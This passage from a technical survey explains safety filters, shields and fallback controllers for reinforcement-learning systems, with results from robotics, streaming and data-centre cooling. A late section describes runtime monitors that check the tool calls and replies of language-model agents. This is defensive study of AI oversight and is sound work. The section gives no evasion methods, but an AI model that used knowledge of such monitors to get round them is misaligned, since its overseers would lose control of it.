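Restricting the learned policy is one cost of a weak fallback. Another is the fallback's own behaviour while it is in control. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of this second cost, which they call recovery regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s, and Q\*(s, β(s)) the return if the system takes the fallback's action once and then acts as well as possible. Recovery regret is the average of

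V\*(s) − Q\*(s, β(s))

over the states that the system visits, where states in which the fallback does not act count as zero. A fallback that halts in front of an obstacle has a high regret if steering around the obstacle would have been just as safe.

Banerjee and colleagues kept the test from model predictive shielding but changed what happens when an action fails it. A planner looks five steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return, considering only sequences that stay in states from which the original fallback could recover. If the planner finds no such sequence, the fallback acts as usual, so the safety guarantee is unchanged.

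The hardest test was a simulated robot that must pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls to reach a goal. With the ordinary fallback, the average return was −0.9 and the filter intervened about 240 times per run. Whenever the robot tried to enter the first opening, the fallback pushed it back out. With the planner, the average return was 13.0 and the filter intervened 24 times per run. The set of recoverable states was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the system did after rejecting an action and from what the learned policy learned from this during training. In an easier version with a single wall, both methods earned a return of 11.6.

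Choosing actions better can therefore recover much of the lost performance without a new fallback. However, the planner assumes a perfect model without randomness. This unoptimised implementation also took about 0.4 seconds per step, which would be too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

### Enlarging the region with longer predictions

Part of the restriction comes from limited computing time. A filter that simulates the fallback for a fixed number of seconds accepts only states from which the fallback reaches safety within that time. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds to stop from 28.3 m/s. If the filter simulates only two seconds, it can approve speeds only up to 16 m/s, however far away the obstacle is.

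Longer simulations of the fallback enlarge the permitted region but take more computing time. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, avoid this tradeoff by having the filter store small regions of states along earlier fallback paths. The fallback provably reaches safety from any state in these regions, so a later simulation can stop as soon as it reaches one. In a simulated test, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) completed its task safely with shorter fallback simulations than the standard method needed.

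A longer simulation does not help where the fallback would fail anyway. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the size of the permitted set as "inherently tied" to the choice of fallback. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) presents a way to compute a new fallback together with a larger set of safe end states. A simpler option is to use several fallbacks.

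### A library of fallbacks

With several fallbacks, the permitted region is the union of their recoverable sets. A second fallback gave Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot only a few more centimetres of freedom, but both fallbacks steered it back to the same path. Fallbacks that do different things, such as braking and swerving, should add more.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that simulates a whole library of fallbacks in parallel, and proves a condition for when the library is large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre, in the library or not, would keep the system at least a distance γ from failure throughout the simulated period. Any fallback in the library whose path always stays less than γ from that manoeuvre's path also avoids failure. Tight situations, where γ is small, therefore need a larger library.

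In one simulation, a car drove at 10 m/s towards one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice, where the tyres had a quarter of their usual grip. The controller had no information about the ice until the car reached it. With braking as the only fallback, between 62% and 78% of the 100 trials failed, depending on the filter. The lowest failure rate with any single fallback was 14%, for changing to the right-hand lane. When the library of fallbacks contained braking, both lane changes and the main controller, no trials failed.

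The single fallbacks had passed their checks on a dry road, so this comparison mostly shows what happens when a fallback's assumptions fail. The library helped because the filter could choose a manoeuvre that still worked on ice. The filter could do this only because the simulation used the correct friction value once the car was there.

A drone simulation tested the effect of library size. Each fallback flew the drone in one of several evenly spaced horizontal directions, and the library also contained stopping and the main controller. In 100 trials for each number of directions, 8 failed with four directions, 5 with 16, and none with 64. Average computing time per decision rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. Zero failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

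The choice among the safe fallbacks also mattered. The filter picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of actions open and then changes the main controller's action as little as that fallback permits. When Kim, Okamoto and colleagues instead picked the fallback that required the smallest immediate change, the failure rate was 34% on the ice and 82% in the drone test with 64 directions. Making the smallest immediate change can mean continuing towards an obstacle until it is too late to avoid it.

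Adding the main controller to the library also means the filter blocks fewer safe actions, because it then simulates that controller's own path. But the guarantee may cover only the simulated period, which was three seconds for the car, and a path that is safe for that long can still lead into a dead end. In a simulated hospital, where a robot had to get out of the way of fast-moving stretchers, 12 of 100 trials with the library still ended in a collision or left the filter without a safe option. Safety is guaranteed indefinitely only if every fallback ends in a state it can hold, the barrier condition is valid for each one, and neither the surroundings nor the dynamics change unexpectedly.

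### When a filter costs nothing

As the permitted region grows, the filter blocks fewer safe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies the limiting case, where the filter blocks only actions after which *no* policy could guarantee safety.

Let Ω\* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Unlike the recoverable set R, Ω\* does not depend on a particular fallback, and it contains the recoverable set of every fallback. An action is safe in state s if every state that could follow it lies in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) such that

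- φ(s, a) is always safe;
- if a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The theorem states that a policy trained and deployed with a perfect filter can earn as high a return as the best safe policy. More precisely, if the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible with the filter in place, then the policy and filter together are safe and earn a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

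The proof assumes that every run starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, that the policy observes the full state, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also uses discounted return. The most demanding assumption is that the designers have a perfect filter.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The learned policy may propose any action a, but the environment executes φ(s, a).

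1. In each state, the actions that the environment can execute are exactly the safe ones. The first property of the filter rules out unsafe actions, and the second keeps every safe action available.
2. The highest achievable return V(s) satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)]. Here r is the immediate reward, γ (in this equation) is the discount factor, which is less than 1, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. With the filter, the maximum is over all proposals. Without it, the best safe policy takes the maximum over safe actions. By step 1, the two maxima are equal.
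3. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. The highest return with the filter is therefore the same as the highest return of any policy that uses only safe actions.
4. No safe policy can do better by using other actions. Any other action might take the system out of Ω\*, and from there every policy has some chance of failure.
5. Running the trained policy through the same filter produces the same actions and rewards as in training, so its shortfall of at most ε carries over.

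Oh and colleagues also show that a learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems still converges with the filter, under the usual conditions on exploration. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, is one such algorithm. The theorem shows that the filter does not lower the best achievable return. But convergence proofs rarely exist for large neural networks, so there is no guarantee that training one will reach that return. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy trained without the filter.

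A perfect filter can be very simple. Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, and its maximum braking deceleration is 8 m/s². If full braking would fail from some state, no other policy can recover from that state either. The recoverable set of full braking therefore equals Ω\*, and the braking rule doesn't reduce performance in the long run. If the car can also swerve, Ω\* is larger, and the same rule is no longer perfect because it excludes states from which the car could recover by swerving.

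### Experiments with a learned fallback

Nobody can compute Ω\* exactly for complicated systems. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method does not scale beyond about six state variables, and their test robot had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. They therefore trained a neural network to avoid failure and used it as the fallback.

The tests used a simulated two-wheel-drive robot from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle without crossing the walls. Oh and colleagues trained each policy five times from different random seeds, with two kinds of filter:

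- The *value-based* filter used a second network's estimate of whether the proposed action was safe.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepted the action only if the robot slowed almost to a standstill without a collision. From there, a trivial policy that applies no torque to the wheels keeps the robot safe.

The rollout-based filter allowed no safety violations on either task during training. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that had no filter. Both filters used the same unverified fallback network. The guarantee came from checking each simulated run up to a known safe stop, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

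The count of zero covers only the task policy's training. Training the fallback took another two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy. The filter also predicted the robot's motion with a simulator, so the tests could not show how errors in the model would affect it.

The filters did not reduce performance. On the goal task, the final returns matched those of the same learning algorithm without a filter. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster and finished with a higher return than any other policy, possibly because the filter kept it from spending training time driving into walls.

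These results agree with the theorem but do not test it directly. Neither filter was perfect, and nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks. An unfiltered policy trained for a limited time may earn a much lower return than that policy. The goal task is also easy to do safely, since the shortest route often avoids the obstacles.

### What the theorem implies for a smaller recoverable set

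A hand-written fallback usually has a recoverable set R that is smaller than Ω\*. Most of the proof still works if R replaces Ω\*. If the filter allows every action that keeps the system in R and no others, a policy trained and deployed with it can do as well as the best policy that never leaves R. Only step 4 fails, because some safe policies do leave R. The long-run cost of the fallback, starting from state s, is therefore

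V\*(s) − V\*\_R(s)

where V\*(s) is now the return of the best safe policy and V\*\_R(s) that of the best policy that stays in R. The cost is never negative, and extending R never increases it. It is zero if some best safe policy stays in R anyway. Enlarging R is worthwhile only if it adds states that a better policy would use.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove a matching result for backup control barrier functions. They also measure how much a weak fallback restricts a policy by training policies with the same filter and two different fallbacks, one designed by hand and one learned. Both fallbacks steer the system into a small region where a linear controller with a proof of safety takes over. The learned fallback can reach that region from more states.

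In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to that limit would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. The error was 0.97 metres with the hand-designed fallback and 0.53 metres with the learned one, although the vehicle kept to its target speed less accurately with the learned one. In the second test, a quadrotor had to fly a loop that went above a 3-metre ceiling. The hand-designed fallback could recover from 60% of the relevant states and the learned one from 84%, and the average position error fell from 1.34 metres with the hand-designed fallback to 0.59 metres with the learned one. All 10,000 test runs in each task were safe with either fallback.

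A weak fallback can roughly double the error of a policy trained to work with it, at least in tasks that push the system against its limits. Yun and colleagues also found that, with a longer prediction, the learned fallback's recoverable set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set in the one cross-section they checked.

If the model is accurate and there is time to simulate the fallback at every step, the hand-written part can be very small. It only has to hold the system safely near a standstill or in a hover, where verification is easiest. A learned fallback can bring the system there from further away, and the filter can check each attempt in simulation before accepting an action.

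## Restricting actions with a shield

Unlike the filters described so far, which start from a written or trained fallback, a shield starts from a rule. The designers state what must never happen and supply a rough model of the environment, and a program works out which actions are safe in each state. The learned policy may then choose any of these safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea from earlier work on reactive systems and illustrated it with a hot-water tank.

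### Computing a shield for a water tank

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, but only while the valve is open. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, which the controller cannot influence. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. How the heater's energy use depends on the water level is not known in advance, so the learned policy has to find the levels that keep energy use low.

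The shield for this tank takes five steps to compute:

1. The designers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The part of the rule that keeps a closed valve closed is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. A program turns the whole rule into an automaton, a finite machine that keeps track of the valve's position and how long it has been there.
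2. The designers build a finite model of the tank, which contains the possible water levels and every change that the flow limits allow. The model needs no probabilities, only a list of what can happen.
3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The system chooses the valve position, the environment chooses the flows, and the environment wins if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
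4. The program solves the game by elimination. It deletes every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which each available action might lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing more disappears. The remaining states form the *winning region*.
5. In each state, the shield allows the actions that lead into the winning region whatever the environment does.

To follow the elimination by hand, suppose the valve is closed and must stay closed for one more second. If the tank contains 1 litre, it may run dry, so this state is lost. A state with 2 litres and two seconds to wait is also lost, because it can lead to the first state one second later. Closing the valve at 3 litres can leave 2 litres with two seconds to wait, so the shield forbids it. If the valve closes at 4 litres, at least 1 litre remains when it may open again, and once it is open, the inflow at least matches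 the outflow. The shield therefore allows the valve to close only at 4 litres or more.

The upper limit follows in the same way. After the valve opens, the level can rise by 2 litres per second for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet close to overflowing.

The winning region corresponds to Ω\*, the largest safe set, so with an exact model the shield is the perfect filter from the optimality theorem. If the model is coarse, the shield may block actions that are actually safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, whatever the policy did afterwards.

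They say the method's main downside is that it needs a model. The algorithm counts the game as won if the environment does something the model rules out, since otherwise the system could never be sure of winning. So the guarantee no longer holds if a leak drains the tank faster than 1 litre per second. Once the observations contradict the model, a shield built this way allows every action, so designers would need to add a separate response for that case.

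### Before or after the policy's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-posed* shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

The preemptive version never has to replace the policy's action, but the policy must be able to choose from a list of actions that changes from step to step. The post-posed version also works with a policy that was trained without the shield. However, the replacement action may not be useful, because the shield checks actions only for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore have the policy rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. It picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

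Simplex, by contrast, always replaces a rejected action with the fallback's. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shield interferes less because it lets the policy choose among the safe actions. A shield can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as the three-second rule for the valve, as well as rules about forbidden states.

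Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

- **Grid worlds:** a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting walls. In one grid, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In another, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the robots without a shield incurred penalties for breaking the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, the only version to find the best route was one that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals.
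- **A simulated car:** a neural network learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest:** in this Atari game, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. A second rule forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the score.
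- **The water tank:** learning algorithms found the best policy with and without a shield, but took much less time with one.

Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. These problems were small, however, and the grid-world shields used exact models. In Seaquest, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, although the policy received only the screen image. A shield for a real vehicle would have to estimate such quantities from sensor data.

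### Larger problems and changing rules

The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state and the actions. Könighofer and colleagues analyse states while the system runs instead of analysing every state in advance. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to analyse the options at the next junction, including every way that other robots might move in the meantime. If the analysis isn't finished in time, the robot needs a safe way to wait. The shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot can still end up in a place where every option is dangerous.

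The rule itself may also change, for example when a robot exploring a building discovers new obstacles. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute one shield in advance for each possible obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.

That alone is not enough, because between two obstacles one shield might allow only a left turn and the other only a right turn, leaving no allowed action. The program therefore deletes such dead ends, then the actions that could lead to them, and so on. To stay safe around obstacles it has not seen, the robot treats everything beyond the range of its sensors as forbidden. In tests, preparing the shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield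 from scratch took up to five times as long. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a slow robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car in traffic.

### Allowing a small risk

An ordinary shield blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, even if that outcome is very unlikely. If a robot might slip on any tile near a pit, the shield may forbid most of the room. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model of how likely each outcome is and allows actions that carry some risk.

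Könighofer and colleagues use a shield that calculates the probability that each action leads to a violation within the next k steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It then compares this probability with that of the safest available action. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and the designers tolerate 5 percentage points more, the shield blocks actions with a risk above 7%. Because the threshold is relative to the safest action, that action is always allowed.

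Limiting the risk at each step does not limit the total risk. A policy that takes a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps fails with a probability of 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a small example that amounts to the following. A robot passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of failure or a detour without risk. At the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. The total probability of failure is 19% if the robot takes one shortcut and 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) if it takes both.

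Suppose the total risk must not exceed 20%. Each shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that tolerates 9 extra percentage points at each step allows both shortcuts. To stay within the limit, the shield has to record whether the robot has already taken a shortcut.

Even a shield with a perfect memory sometimes has to block acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems for which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already respects it. In their proof, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Suppose these states are a left and a right road, the policy can drive safely or crash on each, and the limit is 50%. A policy that crashes only on the left road is within the limit, and so is one that crashes only on the right. A shield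 that leaves both policies alone has to allow a crash on either road, so it also allows a policy that crashes on both and therefore fails every time. The shield can't tell these policies apart because it observes the policy on only one road in each run.

Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that respect the limit but have to favour some acceptable policies over others. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the actions it blocked, one at a time. It calculates the highest total risk that any policy could incur if the action were allowed after the same history, and allows it in future only if that risk stays within the limit. The actions it ends up allowing depend on the order in which it checks them.

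The shield must not make these additions during a run. If it did, it would allow the crash on whichever road the run took, so every run could end in a crash.

Heck and colleagues measured what share of a policy's proposed actions each shield allowed. The table shows their results for policies trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a 20% limit on the total probability of failure. Figures in brackets are the probabilities of failure with the shield in place.

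| Task | Failure without a shield | Ordinary shield: actions allowed | Step-by-step shield: actions allowed | Online shield: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% (0%) | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) |
| Battery management | 47.9% | 77.1% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 87.0% (6.2%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) |
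| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% (0%) | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) |

In the corridor, the ordinary shield blocked 98% of the actions of a policy that was already within the limit. The step-by-step shield had no effect in two of the tasks, so the limit was exceeded in both. On the large drone map, it was more permissive than the online shield and stayed within the limit, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

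The online shield's advantage depends on the limit and the policy. In the corridor, with a limit of 5%, it allowed no more actions than the ordinary shield. It also had no advantage on the small drone map when the policy chose actions at random, probably because such a policy rarely repeats a history. All these results assume that the model's probabilities are correct, and the largest model had about 87,000 states. Allowing a high share of actions does not guarantee a high return, since the return may depend on the few that are blocked.

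### Repairing the policy instead of intervening every time

If a shielded robot passes the same new obstacle every day, the shield may have to correct it every day. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring the proof of safety once instead. The method starts from a learned policy that already has a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in the failure set. B also satisfies B(next state) ≤ λB(current state), where λ is between 0 and 1. Because B starts at or below zero, this condition keeps it there, so the system never enters the failure set.

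A new obstacle invalidates the certificate. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and look for a new certificate inside it, while the old one still applies everywhere else. They first adjust only the last layer of the neural network that represents the certificate. If this fails, they adjust the policy inside the box too, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the policy inside the box. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

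They compared this with Banerjee and colleagues' dynamic model predictive shielding, which is built around a fallback and not computed from temporal logic. The largest gap in success rates appeared on a benchmark called B1 with three new obstacles, over 200 runs:

| | Certificate repair | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 100% | 97% |
| Mean reward | 54.59 | 51.30 |
| Interventions | none | 1,354 |
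| Total computing time | 95.7 s | 573.2 s |

This case is unusual. Shielding also succeeded in every run in 10 of the 12 configurations, which paired each of four benchmarks with one, two or three new obstacles. Lv and colleagues do not report how the six unsuccessful runs on B1 failed. The mean reward was lower with shielding in all 12 configurations, though often only slightly.

Whether shielding or repair takes less computing time depends on how often the system meets the obstacle. On B1 with three obstacles, shielding took about 2.9 seconds per run, so 34 runs of shielding took as much computing time as the repair. In the other configurations, the break-even point was between 40 and 180 runs. Shielding therefore takes less computing time for a short-lived obstacle, and Lv and colleagues recommend it for temporary changes. A shield could also keep the system safe during the repair, which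 took about a minute for the first obstacle on B1 but more than 15 minutes for a simulated pendulum.

Repair also lowers performance. After five new obstacles, the repaired policy's average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's. Like a shield, the new certificate depends on an accurate model of the system.

### When the system itself changes

Brakes wear out and vehicles carry heavier loads, while the shield continues to use the old braking force and mass. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, using a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its shield kept the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, v²/2b, where v is the vehicle's speed and b is the maximum braking force divided by its mass.

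Stolz and colleagues trained five policies on a vehicle with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then varied the mass between 0.4 and 1.6 and the braking force between 0.5 and 3.5, and ran each policy 100 times per setting. When the shield still used the original mass and braking force, vehicles collided with obstacles, mainly if the brakes were weak or the mass was high. At a braking force of 0.5, the true braking distance is four times as long as the shield calculates.

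Entering the new figures in the shield eliminated the collisions without any new training. With weak brakes, the shield intervened more often because it had to allow for the longer braking distance. With stronger brakes, it restricted the policy less, and the vehicle reached its goal more often.

Stolz and colleagues also tried to adapt the policies to the updated shield, either by fine-tuning them for 200,000 steps or by retraining them from scratch for two million. Both methods helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before, but otherwise made little difference. The researchers suspect the task was too simple to show a larger benefit.

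In this experiment, the shield's new figures came directly from the simulator. On a real vehicle, somebody has to notice that the brakes have weakened and measure by how much, and the guarantee does not hold until they do.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, change a database or make a payment. A monitor can check each call before it takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents such a monitor, Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. Developers write the rules in a small special-purpose language, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic. It then restricts the language model's output during generation, much as a preemptive shield offers only safe actions. Across several benchmarks, agents using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of cases, produced no harmful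 outcomes, and were at least as useful as agents with existing safeguards.

This approach suits some rules well, such as one that forbids an agent from issuing a refund before it has checked the customer's identity. The monitor needs only a record of earlier calls. The agent can always obey the rule by not issuing the refund, so there are no lost states and no game to solve.

Other rules resemble the one for the water tank's valve. For example, an agent that takes a database offline might have to bring it back within five minutes, and whether it can depends on how the database responds. Before allowing the shutdown, a shield would have to establish that the agent can meet the deadline whatever happens, which requires a model of everything that might happen. Such models rarely exist for the websites, company software and people that agents deal with.

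*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic is the dominant language for specifying what these agents may do. It also notes that in standard temporal logic a system either satisfies a property or does not, whereas the safety of an agent with random behaviour is a matter of probability. A shield's guarantee holds for any action the policy might propose, so randomness in the language model is not in itself a problem. The agent's surroundings are a harder problem, because a probabilistic shield would need to know how likely each response to a tool call is.

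*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) compares existing safeguards with those used in robotics. GuardAgent turns safety requirements into program code that checks an agent's planned actions. VeriGuard first verifies a set of permitted behaviours and then checks each action against it. Both give stronger assurances than a filter that only classifies text, but they need precise hand-written specifications, and their checks take time. NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit, lets developers define permitted courses of conversation, but such toolkits mostly check individual inputs and outputs, not how a long conversation develops.

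According to Ramnauth and colleagues, such systems, unlike robots, typically lack a defined region in which the main policy may operate and a verified fallback for when it leaves that region. In their system, a second model checks each proposed reply against a set of rules and can reject it, ask for a new one or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the system must estimate the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.

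It is also unclear what the fallback should be. A robot can often stop, and an agent handling refunds can decline to act. But Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a generic or dismissive reply can make an anxious person feel worse, so a stock answer is not a safe state the way stopping is for a robot.

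## Switching when the learned policy meets unfamiliar conditions

A monitor based on a recoverable set needs a model that predicts where each action will lead, which many systems lack. A video player, for example, cannot accurately predict how fast the viewer's connection will be a minute from now. Without such a model, the monitor can only estimate whether the learned policy is still reliable, and switch to a hand-written rule if conditions look too different from those in training.

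Switching to the fallback in unfamiliar conditions does not by itself guarantee better performance. A learned policy can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in unfamiliar ones, and the fallback may do no better, so the case for switching depends on measurements.

### Three signs that a policy may be unreliable

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested three signals for switching to a fallback policy in video streaming. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each at several quality levels. The player picks a level before each download. If the level is too high for the connection, the buffer of downloaded video runs out and playback stalls. The learned policy was Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the quality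 according to how much video is in the buffer.

A *novelty detector* uses only the policy's inputs. At each step, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds, and combines the latest five such pairs (30 for artificial networks) into one sample. A one-class support vector machine is fitted beforehand to find a boundary around most of the samples from the training data. If three samples in a row fall outside this boundary, the player switches to the fallback.

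*Disagreement among policies* concerns the output. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each copy outputs a probability for every quality level. Where the training data settle which level is best, the copies should agree. Elsewhere, their outputs depend more on the random starting weights. The monitor discards the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three are from their own average. The distance of a copy's probabilities p from the average probabilities q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

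Σ p ln(p/q)

If there are only two quality levels and all three copies give the higher one a probability of 0.9, their total disagreement is 0. If they instead give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is about 0.74.

*Disagreement among value estimates* needs only one policy. Five networks estimate the return that this policy will get from the current state, and the monitor again keeps the three estimates closest to the average. Estimates of 40, 42 and 44 have a total distance of 4 from their average, while 10, 40 and 70 have a total of 60 from theirs.

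With either kind of disagreement, the player switches when the variance of the total over the last five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row. A large but constant disagreement would not trigger the switch.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar networks

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network data. Two were recordings, from a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, and four were artificial, with speeds drawn at random from fixed distributions. They trained a separate version of Pensieve on each set and tested each version on all six, so the training and test sets matched in six pairings and differed in 30. The score rose with quality and fell with stalls and changes in quality. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that all three monitors scored equally well in training conditions.

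On networks that matched its training conditions, Pensieve alone always beat the buffer rule. Pensieve with a monitor scored between the two, because the monitor sometimes switched to the weaker rule unnecessarily.

On mismatched networks, Pensieve alone usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than picking quality levels at random. All three monitors improved Pensieve's minimum, average and median scores. The novelty detector had the highest average and minimum, while the monitor based on disagreement among value estimates had the highest maximum. The monitor based on disagreement among policies had a much lower minimum, and its average was below that of random choice.

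Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways to stream. The policies would then disagree even under familiar network conditions, so the calibration had to set a tolerant threshold, which missed real problems. The five value networks avoid this difficulty because they all assess the same policy. The novelty detector trained in under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each policy.

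The experiment supports switching when the mismatch is large, but it is weaker evidence for switching after ordinary changes in a network. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs were between real networks. Streaming is also a low-stakes test, since a late switch stalls the video for a few seconds, whereas a self-driving car may have no time to recover from one.

### Newer streaming systems check individual decisions

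Three streaming systems from 2026 use the learned policy by default and correct only its risky choices. One of them, *SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is designed for Starlink, where speeds can collapse when the connection passes from one satellite to another. It uses a forecast to get a cautious lower estimate of the coming speed, then checks each request against that estimate. Suppose the policy requests a four-second chunk at 20 megabits per second, which is 80 megabits of data. If the cautious estimate is 10 megabits per second, the download could take eight seconds. With only six seconds of video in the buffer, the check would choose a lower quality.

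The share of sessions with more than ten seconds of stalling fell from 22.8% to 7.2%, and the overall quality score fell by 1.8%. The check accounts for only part of the drop in stalling, because Xie and colleagues had also trained the policy to avoid long stalls.

*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds verified rules to existing policies without retraining them. With a policy called SABR, 12.33% of sessions had severe stalls under one fixed rule. A version that also responded to warning signs such as a low buffer reduced this to 11.01%, but it intervened more often (12.48% compared with 11.26%) and lowered the quality score by about 0.9%. With Pensieve, the rules improved both the quality score and safety compared with no rules, because avoiding long stalls raised the score more than the loss in picture quality lowered it. A safeguard therefore need not reduce average performance if the policy it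 corrects makes enough serious mistakes.

Monitors for unfamiliar conditions can miss mistakes that a policy makes in conditions that look ordinary. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes ReGuard, a system that searches for such mistakes before deployment. It looks for realistic network conditions in which the learned policy does much worse than a reference method, which excludes outages in which every method would fail. ReGuard then uses the comparison to derive readable rules. For example, a rule might lower the requested quality when the buffer is low and downloads are slow. When no rule applies, the policy's action stands.

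The first round of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's performance gap in the conditions that ReGuard had found, without reducing performance on normal networks. Hè and colleagues also prove that the policy's worst case is at least as bad as the one the search found, but this bound does not limit how badly the corrected policy can perform.

### Data-centre cooling

Google has used a learned controller with a rule-based fallback to cool its data centres, as described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system drops low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the learned controller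 violates a constraint, the plant automatically goes into a neutral state. Operators can return control to the on-site rules at any time.

The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the system launched, and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, giving up some energy savings for safety.

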